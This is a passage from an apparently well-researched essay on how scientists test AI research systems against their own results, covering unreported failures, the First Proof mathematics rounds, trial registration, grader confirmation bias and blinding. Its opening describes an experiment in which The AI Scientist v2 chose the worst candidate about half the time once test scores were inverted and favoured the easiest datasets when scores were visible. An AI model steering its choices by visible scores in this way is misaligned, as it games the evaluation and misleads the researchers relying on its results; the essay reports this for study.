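| Chose the best candidate, original scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Chose the best candidate, test scores inverted | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Chose the worst candidate, original scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Chose the worst candidate, test scores inverted | 10.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the candidate with the worst training and validation results to choosing it about half the time.

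A source author who reads all the outputs and then decides which one counts is in a similar position. The experiment cannot show how strongly a human scientist would respond, and both programs used models that are now old. But it isolates the effect, which is hard to do with people.

When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each of 20 datasets, it also chose the easiest ones more often. With the scores visible, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when they were hidden. Agent Laboratory showed no such preference and mostly chose the first four datasets on the list.

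Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find the flaws in a set of projects, half of which were flawed. Its accuracy was 51%, no better than chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the code and the logs of every run. For selective reporting, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%, although the model still raised a false alarm on 27% of the clean projects. The reader of a testimonial usually has even less information than a finished paper provides.

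### Successes without a denominator

Mathematics shows how much unreported failures matter, because a proof is either right or wrong and companies now announce many proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", and describe such announcements as a numerator without a denominator. To remedy this, they test every model on a fixed list of 68 open problems, which Bloom chose for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and four other AIs solved none.

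In October 2026, OpenAI did disclose roughly how many problems it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company released results on 372 open problems after posing about 4,000 to its model, a rate of 9%, or about 6% if only full solutions count. The release is still one of the most impressive in the history of mathematics, but for a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on their own problem, 9% is more useful to know than 372. An earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%, which suggests that the rate can vary widely with the choice of problems and the computing power spent on each. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much the wording helped.

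Even a fixed list of questions reflects the taste of whoever wrote it. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this by sampling at random from conjectures made by human mathematicians. A source author could similarly list every question their laboratory has answered but not yet published, then pick one at random to put to the system.

### Registration in medicine

Medical researchers had the same problem with unreported failures, and their main remedy was registration. A public registry lists trials when they start, so anyone can see which ones never reported results. It also records each trial's primary outcome, the one measure that will decide whether the trial succeeded, so researchers can't quietly swap it for one that came out better.

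*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, after the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, only 2 (8%) did. Registration was strongly associated with the change, while industry co-sponsorship made no difference.

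Registration may not explain the whole drop. This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed over those decades. Ordinary heart care improved, for example, which leaves a new drug less room to help, and researchers may have found the easy successes first. But the drop is so large that registration could matter a great deal even if it explains only a fraction of it. The drop suggests that a good part of the earlier success came from freedom over what to report. Scientists who try out a chatbot have far more of that freedom than the heart researchers had.

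### First Proof

The closest thing to registration in AI testing by source authors is First Proof, a project that a group of mathematicians began in 2026. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posted ten questions from their own unpublished research along with encrypted answers, and released the answers about a week later. A sealed answer of this kind lets outsiders check that nobody rewrote it after seeing what the AI systems produced. There have been three rounds so far:

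| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Anyone | The organisers | The organisers |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | About 30 referees, system names hidden | About 30 referees, system names hidden, wrong answers can lose points |
| Best single system | No official score | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
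| Problems that at least one system solved | No official count | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The first round showed that much selection can remain even when the answers are sealed. According to The Sociable, public models offered proofs of all ten statements in the organisers' own trials, and two were correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that at least five proofs from an internal model were probably correct. OpenAI had initially been confident in a sixth but later changed its view. Its staff had tried successive versions of a model still in training, had sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, and for some problems had submitted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". The five successes therefore reflect reruns and mathematicians' help as well as the model's ability. OpenAI disclosed all this and said that the process was less clean than it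 would have liked.

Five correct proofs were still a real achievement. A short hypothesis can match the truth by luck, but luck almost never produces a correct research-level proof, so picking the best of several attempts does much less damage in mathematics than in biology. It still inflates the success rate and hides the human help, but it doesn't affect whether the chosen proof is correct.

Other entrants left out answers. Google's Aletheia released no solution for four of the ten problems. *RMA* (2026) had at least three experts regrade the first-round solutions to each problem without seeing system names. It counted Aletheia's missing solutions as failures only when it compared results over all ten problems. Whether a score is out of six or out of ten makes a big difference, and whoever writes the press release can choose which to report.

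According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some solutions almost impossible to check and often couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done alone. So for the second round they ran four systems on their own servers, with one attempt per problem and no human help. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this as a 70% score, because it pools four systems' results. The editors passed six solutions from ProofCouncil (software from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University that calls several companies' models), five each from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA system, and one from a Princeton system.

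### Disputes over the grades

Even ProofCouncil's score of six is debatable. An OpenAI server error left it with no answer to problem 6, which the model it mainly relied on solved when run alone. *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers' paper, counts six. The editors thought it plausible that the system would have passed a seventh, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than in the previous round, for a total of nine, which makes the June score seven. The difference is small, but the count rose by one even though the organisers were careful and had published their rules.

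Another dispute concerns what a pass should mean. The editors told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution deserved at least "minor revisions", even if its citations were bad. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University (not the Harvard physicist), who had adapted it from a theorem he had already published. Three systems passed, all by following his published proof, and two of them never cited it. A human author who did this would be accused of plagiarism. Schwartz had registered a statement beforehand predicting that a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve the problem fairly quickly. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own, which no system produced. Without this statement, three passes on a problem related to a 50-year-old conjecture would have seemed much more impressive.

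Sam Payne and Jidong Wang registered a forecast for problem 8, giving a sufficiently advanced system a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction and a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly. None of the four systems passed, and the referees disagreed over whether one submission needed major revisions or should be rejected. One problem isn't enough to judge the forecast, but forecasts on 50 problems could show whether source authors tend to overestimate or underestimate AI.

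In the third round, the organisers scored correctness from −1 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as correct. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, built on an open-weight model, none. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege declined to answer five problems and got zero for each, so it was right on three of the five it submitted. A mathematician who has to check every proof by hand may care more about that ratio than about the total.

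GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of First Proof's problems but only 3% of Adamczewski and Bloom's. Both figures are sound, but First Proof used problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages, while Adamczewski and Bloom listed problems that nobody had solved. A source author who tests AI on their own finished work is always using problems that have already been solved.

### What registration cannot fix

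Registration does not stop a scientist from choosing an easy problem, or a prompt that gives the answer away, and then reporting the result in full. First Proof's own choice of problems also affected its scores. For the first round, the organisers tried about 20 questions on leading models and kept ten, to explore the boundary of what the models could do. In the second round, the models that contributors tried beforehand had solved none of the final ten questions. Such screening makes AI look worse than it would on the questions mathematicians ordinarily meet, whereas the page limits probably make it look better.

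A scientist can also run a test privately before registering it. Trying a prompt takes ten minutes, and the scientist can register the test the next morning if it worked. A heart trial takes years and a large staff, so nobody can run it privately first. Having an outside group run the system, as First Proof now does, makes a private trial run less useful but can't rule it out when the model is already public. Logs from the scientist's account would help if the scientist handed over all of them.

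Sealed answers protect a test only until they are published. After First Proof published its October solutions, *Continual Graph Memory* tried its own system on the same problems. It had to keep the system offline and strip hints from the input, and a second language model compared the results with the published answers without reviewing the proofs. That may be a reasonable test, but readers have to trust that the developers kept the answers and hints from the system, which they didn't have to do while the answers were sealed. Suitable new problems are also scarce, because a mathematician may solve only a few a year.

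Some of the most interesting outputs are surprises, such as Co-Scientist's suggestion that the islands might also spread by conjugation. Scientists can't register a test of such an idea before the system suggests it, but they can still register the follow-up experiment.

A sealed answer records what the scientist believed, but it doesn't define what counts as a match. In the second round of First Proof, several correct solutions took a different route from the human proof, so the referees had to judge each on its merits. They could do this because a proof, unlike a biological hypothesis, contains everything needed to check it. When a hypothesis only partly matches the sealed answer, someone still has to decide whether it is the same idea.

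## Comparing the output with one's own hypothesis

A grader who compares an AI system's hypothesis with a known answer has to decide what the output claims and whether the claim is true. Source authors are usually the best judges of whether the claim is true, but they can misread the output because they already know what it ought to mean.

### How a known answer changes the reading

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. For example, a grader with an answer in mind may read a vague sentence as a match. Suppose a capable system states the right mechanism clearly in 60% of its outputs, hints at it in 30% and misses it in 10%, while the figures for an incapable system are 5%, 45% and 50%. If only clear statements count, a match has a likelihood ratio of 12 (60/5) in favour of the system being capable. If hints count too, the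 ratio drops to 1.8 (90/50). A hint alone has a ratio of about 0.67 (30/45), which makes it weak evidence that the system is not capable, so a grader who scores it as a success updates in the wrong direction.

When an output nearly matches a grader's own hypothesis, the grader can also fill in the missing part from memory. The Co-Scientist hypothesis that Gottweis and colleagues called a precise match left out the release of capsids without tails. Someone who has spent years studying that mechanism will think of it as soon as they read about diverse tails, and may not notice that the output never mentions it.

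Scientists tend to scrutinize rival ideas more strictly than their own. Penadés reasonably rejected another system's idea of a single, widely fitting tail because it left something unexplained. But Co-Scientist's hypothesis also had a gap, and the researchers still counted it as a match for their own.

Anchoring is the influence of a starting value or first idea on a later judgement. An author who starts from "it found our answer" and takes off marks for omissions will probably give a higher score than a reader who starts from nothing and adds marks for what is on the page. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes two experiments in which experts anchored on numbers that should not have influenced them. German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and gave longer sentences after higher rolls. Estate agents with an average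 of seven to nine years' experience valued houses after seeing manipulated listing prices, which influenced them as strongly as they did undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it. So even a scientist's sincere assurance that they graded an output with an open mind is weak evidence that they did.

Hindsight bias makes a known result seem more predictable than it was. It can lead a scientist to undervalue an AI system's correct answer as something anyone would have said. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome and then read a report of it. People who had predicted correctly rated the findings as more obvious, but also as more important and interesting, and they rated the study's method more highly. A scientist may likewise find an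 output that matches their own hypothesis both obvious and impressive, and the public may hear only the judgment the scientist chooses to stress.

### Experiments on reviewers and scientists

In the best-known experiment on confirmation bias among scientists, Mahoney (1977, *Publication Prejudices*) sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that championed behaviourist psychology. The manuscript described an invented study of whether rewarding children for an activity spoils their interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists used rewards a great deal and mostly denied that this happens. Mahoney randomly assigned the reviewers to five groups and gave them all the same introduction and method. One group saw results that favoured the behaviourist view. Another saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the results contradicted it. A third saw no results, and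 the last two saw ambiguous ones. Mahoney received 67 reviews.

| | Favourable results | Unfavourable results | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic (0–6) | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Method (0–6) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Presentation of the data (0–6) | 4.3 | 2.6 | – |
| Scientific contribution (0–6) | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation (0 = reject, 6 = accept) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
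| Reviewers who noticed an error in the method | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The reviewers rated an identical method 1.8 points lower when they disliked the results. This may be rational, since a surprising result is some reason to suspect that a study went wrong. The difference in the last row is harder to excuse. An accidental error in the manuscript had eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers with favourable results mentioned this, compared with 10 of the 14 with unfavourable ones. It may be sensible to look harder for mistakes in a surprising paper, but both versions contained this one. A source author who checks an output less carefully when it matches their own hypothesis than when it supports a rival one will let through the same kind of error.

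The groups were small, and the difference in error detection only just reaches statistical significance. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for instead of asking them. But a larger trial found something similar. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers of the no-difference version found more errors, gave the methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend publication.

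One of Mahoney's results counts against the idea that people read vague evidence as support. Two groups of reviewers saw ambiguous results, one with a discussion that interpreted them in the behaviourists' favour and the other with a discussion that interpreted them the opposite way. Both groups mostly recommended rejection, and the interpretation made no significant difference. Reviewers expect clear data, though, and these reviewers did not already know how the experiment had come out. A source author does know the answer, which makes it much easier to find in an unclear text. No experiment seems to have tested this directly with scientists who grade AI outputs.

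Koehler (1993) tested scientists whose beliefs were already known. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the study, Koehler mailed materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied, or roughly 74 and 39 people. Each evaluated an invented experiment on telepathy. Koehler varied whether the result supported telepathy and how good the experiment was, including how it separated the sender from the receiver and whether its judges were blind. Both groups gave better ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their beliefs. The sceptics, who held the more orthodox view, were no less biased than the parapsychologists. They favoured agreeable results slightly more, though the difference was only marginally significant. A scientist who is sure that AI cannot reason may therefore be as unreliable a grader as an enthusiast.

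Koehler also studied graduate students in the sciences. According to Kaplan's (2009) summary in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning*, he concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly if they agree with its findings, and look for problems if they don't. Koehler found a larger effect on general verdicts than on specific, analytical judgements, which is a reason to ask a grader several narrow questions about an output before asking how good it is.

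Scientific training may strengthen the effect. Doebel and Hassani (2023) found in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates. However, only the graduate students and faculty could tell when experimental results were weak.

Scientists who have published on a question also read other people's evidence differently. Panagiotou and Ioannidis (2012) showed the same meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, to scientists who had written the included studies and to specialists in research methods. The scientists who had published significant results were more likely than the methods specialists to believe that a strong association existed. The two groups differ in expertise as well as in what they have at stake, so the scientists might have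 known more.

Expertise is a less convincing explanation when two groups of experts consistently disagree. Goodyear-Smith, van Driel and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of decisions made in meta-analyses of depression screening*, looked at five reviews of whether doctors should screen patients for depression. One group wrote three of the reviews and another wrote two, and the groups reached opposite conclusions every time. *Triangulating meta-analyses* recommends that people who have not published on a topic should do the meta-analyses, and that methodologists should ideally interpret them. It applies this rule to known critics too, and suggests as an alternative that authors from both sides agree on a protocol and interpret the results together.

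### The Chicago survey

Bao, Wu and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2026) ran the largest study of source authors who judge AI outputs, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints, 68% in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, its factual background and the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. All 26 are now old, and the strongest included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

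Bao and colleagues built a filter to keep the puzzle and background from giving away the authors' hypotheses, which would have made the survey worthless. The filter uses embeddings, which turn each sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity score is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and around 0 if the sentences are unrelated. To choose a cutoff, the researchers had a language model rephrase 1,000 of the authors' hypotheses 20 times each. A cutoff of 0.82 caught 95% of these paraphrases. The researchers discarded the text if any sentence in the puzzle or background scored above 0.82 against the authors' hypotheses.

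The filter misses about 5% of paraphrases, and a text can hint at an answer without paraphrasing it. Two people checked 300 of the filtered inputs for clues to the direction of the authors' hypotheses. One judged that 92% gave no clue, and the other judged that 82% gave none. The clues were mostly in puzzles that stated a goal, such as how to enhance something, which reveals the direction of the effect but not its cause.

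Each author then received five AI hypotheses for their own paper, chosen to be as different as possible. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. The team invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part and 5,259 supplied a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Authors gave different ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own. The coefficients below show how much a rating changes when similarity rises by 1, roughly the difference between an unrelated idea and an identical one. Five hypotheses about the same puzzle are unlikely to differ in similarity by nearly that much, so the last column shows the change in rating for a smaller increase.

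| Rating (1–9) | Coefficient | Change when similarity rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being true | +3.42 | +0.34 |
| Feasibility | +2.29 | +0.23 |
| Novelty | −3.15 | −0.32 |
| Willingness to pursue, with the other three ratings held constant | +1.28 | +0.13 |

These figures compare each author's ratings with that author's own average, so differences in generosity between authors don't affect them. They are small but consistent. The willingness coefficient holds the other ratings constant, so authors prefer the more familiar of two ideas even when they rate both as equally novel, feasible and probable. Similar ideas also get higher probability ratings, which make authors more willing still. Chaining the survey's coefficients together gives a total increase in willingness of about 0.23 points for an increase of 0.1 in similarity.

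Whether authors think an idea is true seems to matter more to them than whether it resembles their own. Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single correlate of willingness, but that holds only for the raw coefficients, which are in different units. A one-point rise in rated probability goes with a 0.31-point rise in willingness, and similarity would have to rise by about 0.24 to match that.

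Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, whatever they thought of their quality. Willingness fell by 0.16 points from the least to the most cited scientists in a field, while seniority had no significant association with the ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability. Most of this drop comes from the social sciences, where it was about 0.5 points, compared with 0.06 in biology, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.12 in medicine. The reason may be that a senior scientist with a full laboratory and years of plans has less room for anyone's new idea, rather than prejudice against AI. The survey covered only AI ideas, so it cannot show whether the same scientists would have been more willing to pursue a colleague's.

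Only 6% of the invited scientists took part. Participants resembled the rest in age, publications, citations and previous work with AI, and giving more weight to the kinds of scientists who rarely replied barely changed the results. These checks don't cover unmeasured traits, such as enthusiasm for AI. That matters less for the similarity results, because such enthusiasm would raise a scientist's ratings of all five ideas. It would still be a problem if scientists who are especially attached to their own hypotheses were more likely to reply. The raters also knew that all the ideas came from AI, which may have shifted the ratings as a whole but does not readily explain why ideas closer to their own got higher ratings.

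The survey also suggests that some matches are easy to get. Only 0.8% of papers had a hypothesis that there would be no effect, and every model proposed such hypotheses even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where an author did propose one, none of the models did. So if a laboratory's sealed answer is that A affects B, a model that always predicts effects is already half right. A sealed answer of "no effect" would be a harder test.

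### Knowledge or bias

The scientists surveyed had already done the research. If their experiments supported their hypothesis, a similar hypothesis from an AI system is probably more likely to be true, and they would be wrong to rate it like any other. The survey therefore doesn't prove that scientists are biased towards their own ideas. MacCoun (1998), in a review of how people interpret research, argues that even biased interpretations are defensible under some conditions, as long as those conditions are explicit.

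A simple regression shows why the survey cannot separate the two explanations. Let *R* be an author's rating of how probable an idea is and *S* its similarity to the author's own hypothesis. Let *E* be the probability that the idea is true, given all the evidence the author has, including unpublished data. Then

$$R = a + \beta S + \gamma E + \text{error}$$

Here γ measures how strongly the author responds to evidence, and β is the bias, the extra credit an idea gets just for resembling the author's own. The survey recorded *R* and *S* but had no way to record *E*. If *E* rises by δ when *S* rises by 1, because the author's evidence tends to favour similar ideas, a regression of *R* on *S* alone gives

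$$\text{measured coefficient} = \beta + \gamma\delta$$

The measured coefficient is 3.42. If an unbiased author uses the scale evenly, giving 1 to an idea that is certainly false and 9 to one that is certainly true, then γ is 8. A δ of about 0.43 would then account for the whole coefficient without any bias, meaning that each increase of 0.1 in similarity would raise the chance that an idea is true by 4.3 percentage points. That is easy to believe for authors who have already tested their hypothesis. But the data fit equally well if similar ideas are no more likely to be true than others, in which case δ is 0 and the whole coefficient is bias.

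The novelty ratings are better evidence that knowing the answer distorts judgement. The instructions defined novelty as what an idea adds to the puzzle and background given to the model. The filter had removed the authors' hypotheses from that input, so an idea close to an author's own could add as much as any other. Yet authors rated such ideas as less novel. This looks like hindsight, because the ideas were familiar to the author but were not in the input. Part of the effect may instead arise because the authors' hypotheses, and ideas that resemble them, are closer to the input than more eccentric ideas are.

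To separate knowledge from bias, researchers would have to find out which ideas are true. They could take 100 ideas similar to the authors' own and 100 dissimilar ones, all of which the authors had rated as equally probable, and test them in the laboratory. If 60 of the dissimilar ideas held up but only 40 of the similar ones, the authors had overrated ideas like their own. If about the same number held up in each group, the higher ratings for similar ideas in the survey would reflect knowledge. The ideas compared must have the same rating. Simply adding each idea's truth to the regression would count some honest judgments as bias, because an honest author who doesn't know the truth will use resemblance to a well-supported hypothesis as a clue. The researchers would also have to choose which ideas to test, because the authors would mostly choose ideas like their own.

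An easier design assigns the belief at random. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, psychologists gave one group evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and another evidence that they were warm-blooded. Each group came to believe strongly in the theory it had read about, so the researchers could compare how people with opposite beliefs evaluated data. Because the groups were assigned at random, differences in expertise could not explain a difference between them.

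The same approach would work for matching. Researchers could recruit graders who don't know the answer, tell half of them that the laboratory found mechanism A and the other half that it found mechanism B, and ask all of them whether the same vague outputs state mechanism A:

$$\text{effect of the known answer} = P(\text{“states A”} \mid \text{told A}) - P(\text{“states A”} \mid \text{told B})$$

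The content of an output does not depend on what the laboratory found, so an unbiased grader would score 0. Knowing the finding can justify a different judgment about whether mechanism A is true, but not about what the output contains. The experiment would take a few days and a few dozen graduate students, and it would measure the error that matters most in an informal capability evaluation.

### Writing the matching criteria first

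Without waiting for such an experiment, source authors can write down what will count as a match before they see the output, and seal these criteria with the answer. They should break the answer into separate claims, specify which ones an output must contain, and name anything that would rule out a match, such as an effect in the wrong direction. They should also specify whether only the top-ranked hypothesis counts.

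For the Imperial finding, the list might have looked like this:

| Claim | Known before the test? | In Co-Scientist's top hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only tails | Yes | Taken for granted |
| They use tails from phages of different species | No | Yes |
| Infected cells release cf-PICI capsids without tails | No | No |
| Capsid and tail join outside the cell | Only for ordinary phages | No |

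Co-Scientist would have scored one out of three on the claims that were new for cf-PICIs. It would have passed if the rule required only the diverse tails, which were central to the discovery, and failed if the rule required the whole mechanism. Both rules are reasonable, but it is too late to choose between them fairly because everyone, including anyone who draws up a table like this one, now knows what Co-Scientist wrote.

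Good criteria allow for an answer that differs from the author's and may be better. The RNA-modification label in the MozzareLLM comparison may be an example. A grader could mark such outputs as unresolved until someone tests them. That category should be available for every output, because otherwise authors will use it only for wrong answers they like.

An embedding score cannot replace the criteria. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings do not separate the objects in a hypothesis from the relations between them, so "A increases B" and "A decreases B" can score as very similar even though they contradict each other. AI judges do not solve the problem either. The models that Bao and colleagues tried gave ratings that never correlated with the authors' ratings above 0.35 and mostly fell in the upper middle of the scale. The models also changed their answers about which of two ideas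 was better when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way. Newer models may do better, but someone would first have to check their judgments against people's.

Human graders aren't very consistent either. Mahoney's reviewers expected their recommendations to agree at about 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.30. For the method, they expected 0.69 and got 0.03. If two people separately apply the same criteria to the same outputs, low agreement will show that the criteria are too vague, which a single grader would never find out.

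Even with clear criteria, a person who knows the answer may see it in an output that does not contain it. Forensic scientists address this problem with a procedure called sequential unmasking. DNA from a crime scene is often a mixture from several people, with faint signals that could be real or noise. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's DNA profile knows which faint signals would complete a match, and may accept those and dismiss the others. Under sequential unmasking, the examiner first interprets the crime-scene sample alone and records which signals are real. The examiner sees the suspect's profile only after that, and records any later change to the interpretation and the reason for it.

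In an AI test, the output corresponds to the crime-scene sample and the sealed answer to the suspect's profile. The source author cannot forget the answer, so somebody else has to do the first reading. A scientist from a neighbouring field could list each output's claims in plain sentences, without filling any gaps. The author would then compare this list, not the original text, with the criteria. An author who thinks the reader missed something could point to the passage, and the record would show both versions. Under this procedure, the author at Imperial would have had to add the capsids without tails in writing.

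The reader needs to know enough to understand the output but must not know the laboratory's result, so the laboratory has to find this person while the result is still secret. In a small field, everyone qualified may have already heard it at a conference. Reading the outputs also takes time, perhaps an afternoon for five long hypotheses. That is little compared with the years of research that produced the result, but much more than most scientists spend trying out a chatbot.

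## Judging without blinding

Clear criteria limit what a grader can count as a match, but the grader still knows where the output came from. Scientists who test AI on their own work usually know that an AI wrote the answer, which company made it, how long they spent on the prompt and what their colleagues expect to hear. Any of this can change the score. Medical researchers use the term observer bias for systematic errors in assessment caused by what the grader knows or expects.

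The error can go in either direction. A grader who expects little from a machine may be so surprised by a competent research plan that they rate it above the same plan from a postdoc. Another grader may resent the machine and punish mistakes they would forgive in the postdoc. Someone who has coached a system for two weeks probably wants that time to have been worthwhile.

### Unblinded assessors in clinical trials

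Medicine has the most evidence on how large the error is. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies that compared results with and without blinding. It used the ratio of odds ratios for outcomes that a patient either has or does not have.

The odds of an outcome are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group, so if the outcome is bad, a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. The last step compares two sets of assessors:

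$$\text{ratio of odds ratios} = \frac{\text{odds ratio with unblinded assessors}}{\text{odds ratio with blinded assessors}}$$

A value below 1 means that the treatment looks better when assessors know who received it. Suppose that 50 of 100 untreated patients are still ill after a month, and that blinded assessors judge 40 of 100 treated patients to be still ill. The odds of still being ill are 1 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 0.67. With a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86, unblinded assessors would get an odds ratio of 0.57. They would judge only about 36 treated patients to be still ill, so the apparent benefit would grow from 10 patients in 100 to about 14.

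*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) summarises studies of subjective outcomes, such as a doctor's rating of symptom severity. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson led those studies and co-wrote the summary. The table gives the main estimates from both reviews, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| What the researchers compared | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
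| Blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Pitre and colleagues |
| Trials with and without blinded assessors | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Pitre and colleagues |
| Trials with and without blinded assessors, adjusted | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Pitre and colleagues |
| Trials with and without blinded assessors, objective and subjective outcomes together | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) | Page and colleagues |
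| Same trials, subjective yes-or-no outcomes | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | Page and colleagues |
| Same trials, subjective judgement of when an event occurred | 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) | Page and colleagues |

The last row uses hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events happen, but values below 1 mean the same thing. For subjective outcomes on a numerical scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. That converts to a ratio of odds ratios of about 0.66, close to the 0.64 for yes-or-no outcomes. In the example above, a ratio of 0.64 would double the apparent benefit, from 10 patients in 100 to 20.

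### Why the estimates disagree

Comparisons between trials can mislead because trials with unblinded assessors may have other faults too. A common one is poor allocation concealment, which means that the person enrolling patients can find out which group the next patient will join. A doctor who knows this can steer healthier patients towards the new treatment, which will then look better no matter who assesses them. The adjusted estimate of 1.04 accounts for this fault and shows no exaggeration.

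But the adjusted estimate comes from only one study, while the unadjusted 0.82 comes from 12, so the two figures cover different trials as well as differing in adjustment. Pitre and colleagues rate the certainty of the adjusted figure as very low. They also discuss MetaBLIND, a large 2020 study in the *BMJ*, which found no average difference between trials with and without blinding, though its estimates were imprecise enough to allow for bias in either direction. MetaBLIND is probably the source of the 1.04, in which case the two results are one piece of evidence.

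Comparisons between trials can also hide a bias that exists. Researchers are most careful about blinding when an outcome is easy to misjudge, so unblinded trials may be the ones that need blinding least. Many trial reports also omit whether assessment was blinded. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials from leading medical journals in which some of the people involved knew the treatments and someone had to assess the outcome. Only 26% reported blinded assessment, and 51% gave no information either way. Sorting such trials into blinded and unblinded groups will therefore misplace some of them, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

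Comparisons within a trial avoid most of these problems because blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. They are also the closest medical equivalent of grading an AI output, where one expert could read a text knowing its source and another could read it without knowing. The two assessors may still differ in more than blinding. One of the three studies behind the 0.86 compared local investigators with independent central reviewers in cancer trials, and a local investigator may know a patient's history and hope for a recovery. But source authors also know the case and care how it turns out. The within-trial results are therefore a better guide to a source author's subjective judgement than the null result from MetaBLIND.

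The within-trial studies also include a case where the bias probably went the other way. In some trials of treatment for an eye infection, patients received a drug either by mouth (the new method) or through a drip. Unblinded assessors judged the new method less favourably than blinded ones did, with a ratio of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82). The interval just includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. But we would expect it if the assessors thought a pill would be weaker than a drip, and it suggests that unblinded assessors favour whatever they expect to work, which is usually, but not always, the new treatment.

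### The likely cost in an AI test

We can use these ratios to estimate roughly how observer bias would affect a test of AI. Suppose that knowing the source multiplies the odds of a favourable verdict by 1/0.64, or about 1.56, for every system. In the earlier strict test example, the pass rate would rise from 90% to about 93% for capable systems and from 5% to about 8% for incapable ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass would then fall from 18 to about 12. If we use the milder ratio of 0.86 instead of 0.64, the likelihood ratio would fall only to about 16.

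That is a modest loss compared with the damage from vague criteria, which can reduce the ratio to below 2. If graders of AI outputs are no more biased than assessors in trials, a scientist with one free afternoon would do better to spend it writing the matching criteria than hiding the source. But the graders may well be more biased, because trial assessors usually work with fixed scales and most people who try out a chatbot do not.

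Observer bias does more harm when a test compares two systems and the grader favours one. If the systems are equally good, a bias that multiplies the favourite's odds of winning by 1.56 makes it win about 61% of the comparisons, and many published advantages are not much larger than that.

### Blinded comparisons of research ideas

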